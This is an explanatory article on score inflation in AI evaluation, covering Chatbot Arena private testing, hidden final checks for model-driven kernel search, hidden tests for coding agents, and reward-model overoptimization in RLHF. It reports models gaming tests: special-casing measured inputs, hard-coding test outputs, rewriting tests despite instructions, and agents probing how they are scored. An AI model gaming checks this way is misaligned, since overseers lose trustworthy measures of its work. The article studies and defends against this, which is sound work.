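Some questions on Chatbot Arena repeat earlier ones, so a developer with a large sample of recent questions can see some of next month's test questions in advance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 conversations from the site and found that about 20 percent of the questions were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January.

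### Private testing before the release of Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on Arena. From January to March 2025 they collected battles (the site's word for its two-model comparisons) and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Including Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, Meta had 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. Meta's usual number may also be lower, because the period covered the run-up to its release of Llama 4.

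Arena reported each variant's results privately to its developer and then removed the variant from the site. The developer could release the variant with the best score and never mention the others.

In early April 2025, Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place. Users were confused because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Maverick may have ranked so high because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that the model was customized, and that Meta had interpreted their policy differently than they expected. The operators published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the ranking and promised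 to update the rules.

This is a worse problem than picking the luckiest of several variants. More votes would have made the customized Maverick's score more precise, but it would still have been the score of a different model from the one Meta released.

### What choosing the best score is worth

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so publishing only the best rating raises the published score by about 15 points on average. With 27 variants, the gain would be about 20 points.

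IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported a ranking in early September 2026 in which the leader had 1507 points and all of the top ten had at least 1492. A chance gain of 15 points could have brought the tenth model level with the first.

More votes shrink the gain, just as more test labels do on Kaggle. The leader had 27,189 votes and a margin of error of 5 points, so its standard error was about 2.5. At that precision, picking the best of ten equally good variants would add only 4 points. Votes cast after release also reduce the effect of early luck. If a variant wins its private test with 1,200 votes and collects 2,000 more after release, pooling all the votes would cut the expected exaggeration from 15 points to about 6.

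Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck could easily produce the 17-point gap between the identical copies, since the ratings have margins of error of about 20 points. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version, though luck may have exaggerated the difference.

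In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants, apparently from an earlier simulation.) A 50-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise alone would produce that much spread only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes, so most of the simulated gain probably comes from real differences between variants. If the variants' true ratings and the voting noise each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants would score about 22 points above average, and half of that lead would reflect a higher true rating.

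Luck also varies more independently between models on Arena than on a fixed test, where similar models share much of it. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants may need a statistical correction only as large as 5 to 19 independent ones would. On Arena, even identical copies face different users and questions. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive under different assumptions about similarity.

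### Unequal access to questions and votes

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends it. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20 percent sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. OpenAI's and Google's models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka's. Cohere found that running three variants instead of one raised the share of questions it collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

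To test how much Arena data improved performance, the researchers fine-tuned the same small model three times, taking none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training examples from Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The win rate was 23.5 percent with no Arena data, 42.7 percent with 30 percent and 49.9 percent with 70 percent. Scores on the MMLU exam were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, respectively.

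Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. That is plausible, but practice at answering users' questions might make a model a better assistant without teaching it more of the facts MMLU tests. A fairer comparison would have used conversations with people who had never visited the site.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main findings.

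The operators objected that the original simulation of the gain from private testing drew scores from a distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Their own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation used above gives about 14, so the two sides have little reason to disagree about how much luck alone can raise a score. The operators call the effect negligible in *Feedback on Figure 7*, which is hard to accept when 15 points can cover the whole top ten. They argue more convincingly that choosing a variant users really prefer is not a statistical error, and that helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's job.

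They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two equally good copies after seeing their scores will benefit from the noise.

The operators denied favouring large companies. They wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. They had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting image models, which was two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. They also said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, they promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that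 the existing one had not made this clear. Even with equal permission, a university group with one model benefits less than a company with 27.

Part of the dispute over data was about what counts as an open model. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open models and gave 40.9 percent instead, because the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper now lists fully open-source models (8.9 percent) and open-weight models (29.7 percent) separately, which together come close to the operators' figure. The operators acknowledged that they showed the best models more often and said this was to improve the experience for users, but it also gives the leaders more data.

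Their last objection was that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the training experiment did not measure a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, so the size of any gain on Arena remains unknown.

### Private testing in 2026

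In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. It also promised a public list of retired models, because Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing while the official list named only 47. In September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began marking any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary", however few variants its developer had tried. The mark stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the changelog does not give a number.

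Arena also tightened its rules on model substitution, the problem in the Maverick case. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, requires a developer that wants a score before the official release to confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena still allows developers to choose among variants using private scores. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple variants before a release and sets no fixed limit on the number. Arena shares the scores privately, along with conversation data to help developers improve their models, and doesn't require them to publish the scores of variants they abandon. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during the test, but once Arena starts testing a public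 model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score regardless of the result.

Arena now has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. The customers include the laboratories Arena ranks, and Sacra, an investment research company, writes that they can use the service to test models before release. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* reports that some of the ranked companies also back Arena. None of this shows that Arena alters scores, but a rule to publish every result would make the service less appealing to the laboratories that buy it.

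Chatbot Arena withholds private scores from the public but shows them to developers, although reducing gaming would require withholding them from developers. Developers can use the scores to decide which model to release, so they have as much incentive as ever to please voters. Kaggle's teams, by contrast, cannot use private scores to choose an entry. The public sees only the winning model and cannot tell how many attempts it took, so it cannot judge how much of the score is luck.

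Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Publishing just the number of variants and votes after a launch would let readers estimate how exaggerated a score is, without revealing the company's plans in advance. Hays and colleagues proposed a way to counter a related trick, entering several copies of one model publicly. Each developer would have to rank its own models, and if the votes contradicted that ranking, all the models involved would get the lowest of their scores. An extra copy would then give the developer almost no advantage.

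Arena could stop lucky results in private testing from inflating a model's public score by counting only votes cast after the model's release. It has restricted votes by date at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from July 1 onwards. But a developer could still choose, out of 27 variants, the one that flatters users most. To prevent that, Arena would have to stop showing developers the scores before they decide what to release.

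## A final check hidden from automated code search

Developers on Arena see private scores before they decide what to release. In an automated search, software decides which version to keep, and its operators can withhold a score from it until the search ends. Researchers can then compare the withheld score with the one that guided the search.

### A search that keeps the better program

The search starts with a working program and a test that scores it. A language model receives the program, its score and usually some detail about what went well or badly, and writes a new version. If the new version scores higher than the current best, it becomes the current best. The search repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, and then the operators run the best version once on a test that the search has never used.

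In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a search loop that built each attempt on the best version so far with one that went back to the original every time. They tested both on prompts and short programs. Building on the best version raised accuracy on held-out examples by 24 percentage points, averaged over seven tasks. An operator who hid every score would lose this gain, because the search could not tell which version to build on. It is therefore more practical to show the search one score and hide another.

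Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, did this with kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip (GPU). There were two suites of kernels, one with ten scientific calculations, such as heat flow and gravity, and one with twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each searched for faster versions of the kernels over 10 to 15 rounds, and 65 searches finished. Nobody asked the models to exploit the test.

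Each kernel had to work in a variety of settings, such as different problem sizes or number systems. The search measured three settings per task and calculated the kernel's speed in each as a fraction *f* of the most the chip could achieve. The visible score was the geometric mean,

*S* = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any answer was wrong. A kernel that reached 20, 25 and 30 percent of the chip's limit would score 24.7 percent. Gallego kept one further setting for the final check. The models knew how the score worked and received exact timings for all three measured settings, which leaks far too much information for the visible score to guarantee anything about other settings.

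### Why 16 of 53 wins did not carry over

Gallego counted a final kernel as a win if it scored at least 1.05 times as high as the original on the measured settings. Of 53 wins, 37 also gave correct answers and ran at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the hidden setting. The other 16, or 30 percent, failed this check. The table gives an example of each kind of failure, and of a kind of special-casing that let kernels pass. Speeds are relative to the original kernel.

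| What happened | Example | Measured settings | Hidden setting | Number of kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the measured case was fast | Sumcheck, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | 9 |
| Code that the search never ran had an error | Table lookups, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong answers | 2 |
| The method suited only the measured data | Filling buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× | 3 |
| The hidden setting left no room to improve | Goldilocks transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40× | 1.01× | 2 |
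| The kernel had special code for a hidden setting that the task description revealed | Keccak hashing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× | 4 (all passed) |

Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies tables of numbers together. All the measured settings used two tables, while the hidden one used three and a different number system. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast routine for two tables and left slower, general code for any other number. Its explanation began, "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)." On the hidden setting, Claude's kernel gave correct answers but ran slower than the original kernel. GPT-5.5's kernel was 10.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 4.28 times as fast on the hidden one, so a large improvement was possible there.

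The table-lookup task can use either of two number systems, and the search measured only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for both, but its code for the unmeasured one had a slightly wrong constant. The search never ran that code, so the mistake had no effect until the final check. GPT-5.5 used the right constant, and its kernel ran 27.2 times as fast as the original on the hidden setting.

In the bucket task, a kernel adds points to thousands of buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly, but the hidden data sent about 38 percent of them to one bucket. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel gave each bucket to a single worker, which was efficient until one worker had a large share of the job. The kernel relied on the even spread in the measured data and did not check which setting it was running.

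Two failures were harmless. The hidden version of the Goldilocks transform, for example, is so large that memory speed limits any kernel, including the original.

The 37 successes include the four kernels in the last row, but those four mean less because the task description accidentally included the name of the variant that the hidden setting would use. The task was Keccak, which computes digital fingerprints, and the variant was SHAKE128. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate code for that variant, and the final check ran that code.

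The 30 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often the search fitted the test. Without the two harmless cases, it falls to 26 percent. On the other hand, four of the successes had help from a hint, and another kernel's gain counted as carrying over even though it shrank from 8.36 times to 1.18 times. The sample is also small, with one chip and one search for each pairing of task and model. Gallego repeated three of the searches. One repeat gave nearly the same result, and another found no faster kernel. The third, on sumcheck, produced a kernel with different special code that again ran at about 0.89 times the original speed on the hidden setting.

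An AI model, Claude Fable 5, sorted the failures into groups using written rules, and Gallego reviewed its decisions. A second AI grader that had not seen those decisions agreed on 15 of 21 kernels. The speeds on the hidden setting do not depend on this sorting, so the finding that 16 wins did not carry over is more reliable than the number in each group.

Of the nine kernels that were fast only in the measured case, most ran at close to the original speed on the hidden setting, and two were much slower. One of those two performed a kind of multiplication used in cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared routine to use small tables of stored results. The measured settings needed the routine 3 times per worker, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The hidden setting needed it 15 times, which overflowed the chip's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times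 the original speed. Searching the code for suspicious "if" statements would have found nothing. A hidden check that tested only for correct answers would also have missed the slowdown, so Gallego advises measuring speed as well.

The same thing can happen outside GPU programming. *EliteTable* (2026) used a search to write programs that control simulated machines, and tested them on new episodes only after the search had finished. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, the median change in score on the new episodes was negative.

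### Whether the search or the model is responsible

Some of the nine kernels may not count as gaming the test. Programmers often write fast code for the common case and slower code for everything else. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats code written for one input size as legitimate, and its hidden tests change only the numbers in the input. By that standard, three of Gallego's nine kernels were legitimate, because they only had special code for particular sizes. However, Gallego's task descriptions asked for kernels that work in any setting, and anyone who used one of these three at another size would not get the advertised speed.

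Gallego argues that selecting for high scores is enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody intends it. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models also contribute to it. They asked seven models to write each kernel in a single step, with no score to respond to, and kept the fastest correct version out of five. One task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned any input of the test's size unchanged. It appeared to be 374 times as fast as the ordinary version. Hidden tests that included negative numbers exposed the shortcut, and similar shortcuts affected 11.6 percent of the problems.

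A search makes matters worse by selecting such shortcuts over real solutions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. An early version had 7,900 lines and passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another version was only a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

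### What happened when Gallego removed the hints

Three of the cryptography task descriptions had revealed the hidden setting. Gallego ran 18 new searches on these tasks, using each of the three models once with the original description and once with the hint removed. Four of the nine final kernels from the searches with hints had special code for the hidden setting, and all four special cases disappeared when Gallego removed the hints.

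The searches without hints produced one new special case, GPT-5.5's code for 32-byte values, which happened to be the hidden setting of a task on digital signatures. The model could have known this size from public sources, since 32 bytes is standard in cryptography. It had also made the other sizes fast, and the kernel ran 20.8 times as fast as the original in the final check.

Removing the hints did not make the kernels fail more often. Seven of nine passed with the hints, and eight of nine passed without them. Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's kernel for a calculation in the encryption standard Kyber, which ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the hidden setting with the hint and 0.68 times without it. Gallego concludes that the hint had masked a failure to generalize. But on the same task, the other two models' kernels failed with the hint and passed without it. Results evidently vary a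 lot from one search to the next, so a single pair of searches cannot show how a hint affected speed.

The evidence about the code itself is stronger. The hidden setting for Kyber involved the number 8,380,417, which nobody is likely to choose by accident, and no model wrote special code for it without the hint.

### Why the hidden setting must be hard to guess

The 32-byte case shows that a setting can be secret and still be easy to anticipate. Suppose the hidden setting is equally likely to be any of *M* values, and a kernel has special code for *L* of them. The chance that the kernel is prepared for the hidden setting is then

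*L*/*M*.

Calculations like Kyber's use a modulus, the number at which their arithmetic wraps round to zero. Only a few values are standard, including 3,329, 12,289 and 8,380,417. If the hidden setting could only be one of those three, three special cases would cover every possibility. Ten special cases would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a hidden problem size drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities.

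In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with fast, specialized code for each value listed in the description, and it passed the final check fairly. A kernel that handles every standard value well may be exactly what its users need, but passing such a check is little evidence of how it would perform on unlisted values.

Hidden problem sizes need to be chosen with care because people and models both tend to pick powers of two. Gallego's hidden sizes included 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two, and these exposed kernels with special code for 256, 1,024 and 2,048. A kernel can also check for a range of sizes, so one special case can cover thousands of values. Changing the pattern of the data, as in the bucket task, better tests whether a method works in general, because a single "if" statement cannot easily detect the change.

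A hidden setting that nobody can guess ensures that the final check will reveal when the search has fitted the measured settings, but it does not prevent that fitting. Operators can discourage special-casing during the search by repeatedly changing the visible test. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) comes from a competition that first graded kernels on fixed inputs. The researchers let their search exploit properties of those inputs, and it produced ten shortcuts. When the organizers began generating new inputs, the researchers judged that six of the ten would fail. The researchers eventually banned the shortcuts, excluded 44 results that used them from their analysis, and recommended varying the inputs from the start.

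They also recommended putting a ban in the search's first instructions, but Gallego's experience suggests that instructions alone are weak protection. The sumcheck description included an instruction not to hard-code particular settings. Claude Opus 4.7 complied by writing a kernel that read the number of tables from its input, but the kernel then checked whether that number was two.

### Coding agents that cannot see the tests

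Most programmers who use AI give a task to a coding agent rather than run a search over kernels. The agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, works until the project's tests pass. To measure how often agents cheat in this situation, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (*ImpossibleBench*, 2025) gave them tests that conflict with their instructions. For example, a test might require a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating.

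In one version of the benchmark, made from 349 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the tests also contradicted each other. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of these problems, despite instructions to stop and report faulty tests. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the tested inputs, or created objects that counted as equal to anything.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero. The experiment's design partly guarantees this, because an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. The experiment shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not that it makes an agent less willing to cheat. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original problems, which they could solve honestly.

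Zhong and colleagues also let agents read the tests but not edit them. Honest performance recovered, and cheating by rewriting the tests stopped. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly in that way, but agents could still write special code for the tests they read.

Newer models still sometimes edit tests when they can. *The Memory Trap* (2026), which studies how agents draw the wrong lessons from harmless past interactions, used the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests in 21 percent of sessions in one condition and 68 percent in another. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 11 and 14 percent.

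Some of the honest performance that agents lose when tests are hidden may be recoverable. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), visible tests warn agents when a change breaks something that used to work, and they reveal the names and conventions that later code will require. The missing names are a flaw in the task description, as they were in SWE-bench Verified, and a fuller description could supply them while the tests stay hidden.

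The lost warnings are harder to replace, because agents are not good at testing their own work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages and wrote their own tests. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the new feature passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents without the official tests left the requested software library incomplete, while agents that had the tests put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

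A compromise is to show agents some tests and hide others. Zhao and colleagues did this for 30 large programming tasks. Each visible test covered one feature, while the hidden tests combined features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many hidden ones. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap between the two pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler. It made little difference on several other tasks.

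Zhao and colleagues are too broad in calling the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designer did not intend. Deliberate exploits like the table of stored outputs were rare, and a much larger share of failures came from features that worked separately but not together. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent honestly doing its best would probably show a gap too.

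Hidden tests can also give the wrong verdict on a single solution. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) withheld up to ten tests for each of 154 difficult programming problems. Three of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions passed every test despite relying on shortcuts that would not work in general. Some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. An AI judge that read the code was more accurate. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5, as the judge, wrongly flagged one solution and missed none of the known cheating, though the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour in all.

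Agents may also cheat less if they have an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3, with little loss of honest performance. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Limiting feedback by allowing one submission instead of several made a smaller difference, lowering average honest performance from 83 to 80 percent and cheating from 38 to 33 percent.

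### How a hidden score can influence the search anyway

A final check is no longer independent of the search if people use its result to improve the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work with AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs much as Gallego's loop does. The researchers typically ran a small search, looked at the held-out results, worked out why they were worse than the scores the search had optimized, and then ran a larger search. This is a sensible way to fix a bad test, but a trustworthy final figure then requires another test that nobody has used.

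*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a milder case. Its search for faster kernels never receives the official benchmark scores, but the people running it use the public standings to decide which kernels to submit and where to direct computing time. These occasional decisions give the search far less information than a score after every attempt would, but they mean the official scores are no longer completely independent of the search.

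Agents may also try to discover a hidden score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 put much effort into learning how they were scored. Gallego's models had little opportunity to do this because they could only propose code for other software to run, but an agent that can use files and networks needs a final check that it cannot access.

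## Rewards held back, stopped or withdrawn in training language models

Reinforcement learning uses a score to change the model itself, whereas a code search uses it to choose which program to keep. A language model writes answers, something rates them, and software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. After thousands of adjustments, the model can adapt to the rating much more closely than a kernel can in 15 rounds of search. Developers cannot hide the rating from the training process, which learns from it, but they can keep a better measure in reserve, stop training early, or remove a harmful reward.

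The rating often comes from a reward model. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. It can then rate millions of answers that nobody has time to read. A weakness of this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is that training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model rates highly, including some that it rates too highly.

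### Why quality can fall while the reward rises

A reward model can be wrong in ways that do little damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider one whose rating equals the true quality of an answer plus random noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, the share of each extra point of reward that reflects better quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

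If the noise in the reward varies as much as the quality of the answers, half of every gain in reward is a real gain in quality. The reward overstates the improvement, as the top score on a leaderboard does, but answers with higher rewards are still better on average, so noise of this kind cannot make quality fall.

Answer quality falls during training only if the reward model's errors get worse. Suppose the longer answer was usually the better one in the original comparisons, so the reward model learned to favour length. Training then produces answers longer than any that people compared. At some point the extra length makes answers worse, but the reward model has no examples of this and keeps rating longer answers higher. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

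Not every flawed reward leads to harmful optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that rates every answer too high by the same amount, and therefore still ranks them perfectly. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which true quality rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

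### A gold reward that training never uses

Measuring overoptimization with people would require fresh human ratings at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold reward model, and treated its ratings as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90 percent of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

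They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-*n* selection leaves the model's weights unchanged. They measured how far each method moved the answers from those of the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both produce the same answers equally often and grows as their answers diverge. For best-of-*n* selection, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

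Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable.

If α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the best-of-*n* curve is *d*(1 − 0.1*d*). Its slope, 1 − 0.2*d*, is zero at *d* = 5, where the gain peaks at 2.5. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = 10.

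| Number of answers to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, since Gao and colleagues tested no more than 60,000 answers. Up to that point, the evidence for the shape of the curve is good, because they chose it after seeing results for at most 1,000 answers and it correctly predicted the rest. Some of their proxies were poor enough that the gold score peaked and then declined within the range they tested.

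The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently than the best-of-*n* curve. It peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, whereas the best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same reward, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

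Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. A common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, made training stop improving sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. In this experiment, it therefore worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

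Their gold model also stands in for human raters. Real raters can prefer an answer that only looks right, and the experiment leaves out that source of error. It also leaves out deliberate manipulation, because the models were too weak to attempt it.

Developers can replace a proxy once a model begins to exploit it. If they divide a run into *k* equal stages and retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each new reward model adds less than the one before. This assumes that α and β stay the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimization, also with diminishing returns.

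*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs when developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality.

### When to stop

Developers can stop training at the peak of these curves, but using the withheld measure to find the peak makes that measure less independent of training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a stopping rule that requires no access to the true reward, only a limit on how much it could differ from the proxy.

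One can describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every possible behaviour is then a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction in which to move. Training moves the behaviour straight in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, and then along that face. Moving along the face still raises the proxy reward, but it may lower the true reward.

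Suppose the developers are confident that the directions of the two rewards differ by at most an angle θ. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction could be as much as θ + φ away from the path. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, training may be making the true reward worse. This happens when

cos φ < sin θ.

The left side is the proxy reward a step earns, as a fraction of what an unobstructed step of the same length would earn. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when steps earn less than half of that maximum.

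Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The rule has to prevent a fall in every true reward that the developers consider possible, so it often stops training while the actual one is still rising. It makes sense mainly where a fall would be dangerous, because the loss is large and the true reward usually would not have fallen anyway.

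Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder. Nobody can list all the situations such a model might face, and developers rarely know θ. They could estimate it by asking experts to rate some behaviour, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approach the question through the amount of preference data. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* different answers, of which some fraction *p* are relevant to a given question. For every other answer, the data provide no information about quality. Even a perfect learner can therefore do little better than choose the best of about 2*pM* answers. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and *K* is the KL divergence, the true gain is at most

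σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

This explains why Gao and colleagues' gains grew with √*K* at first. It also suggests when to stop, because once *K* passes ln(1 + 2*pM*), moving further cannot raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, all relevant to every question, that happens at a divergence of about 13. Because the limit grows so slowly with the amount of data, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 37 percent.

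Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) fitted the best gold score closely (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while growth in proportion to *M* fitted much worse (0.571). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. Reinforcement learning uses up divergence faster, so developers who use it cannot take the figure of 13 as a stopping point.

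### Hidden judges for newer kinds of reward

By 2026, developers were training many models on rewards that did not come from a reward model of this kind. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, which removes the need to predict human preferences, but the check may be incomplete. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks whose true reward could be calculated exactly for every answer. A checker that looked only at the outcome could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones and picked the wrong one 50.4 percent of the time. Another imperfect checker picked wrongly 20.8 percent of the time, and in every repeated run, training on it produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training comes to favour answers that exploit a checker over correct answers with the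 same reward.

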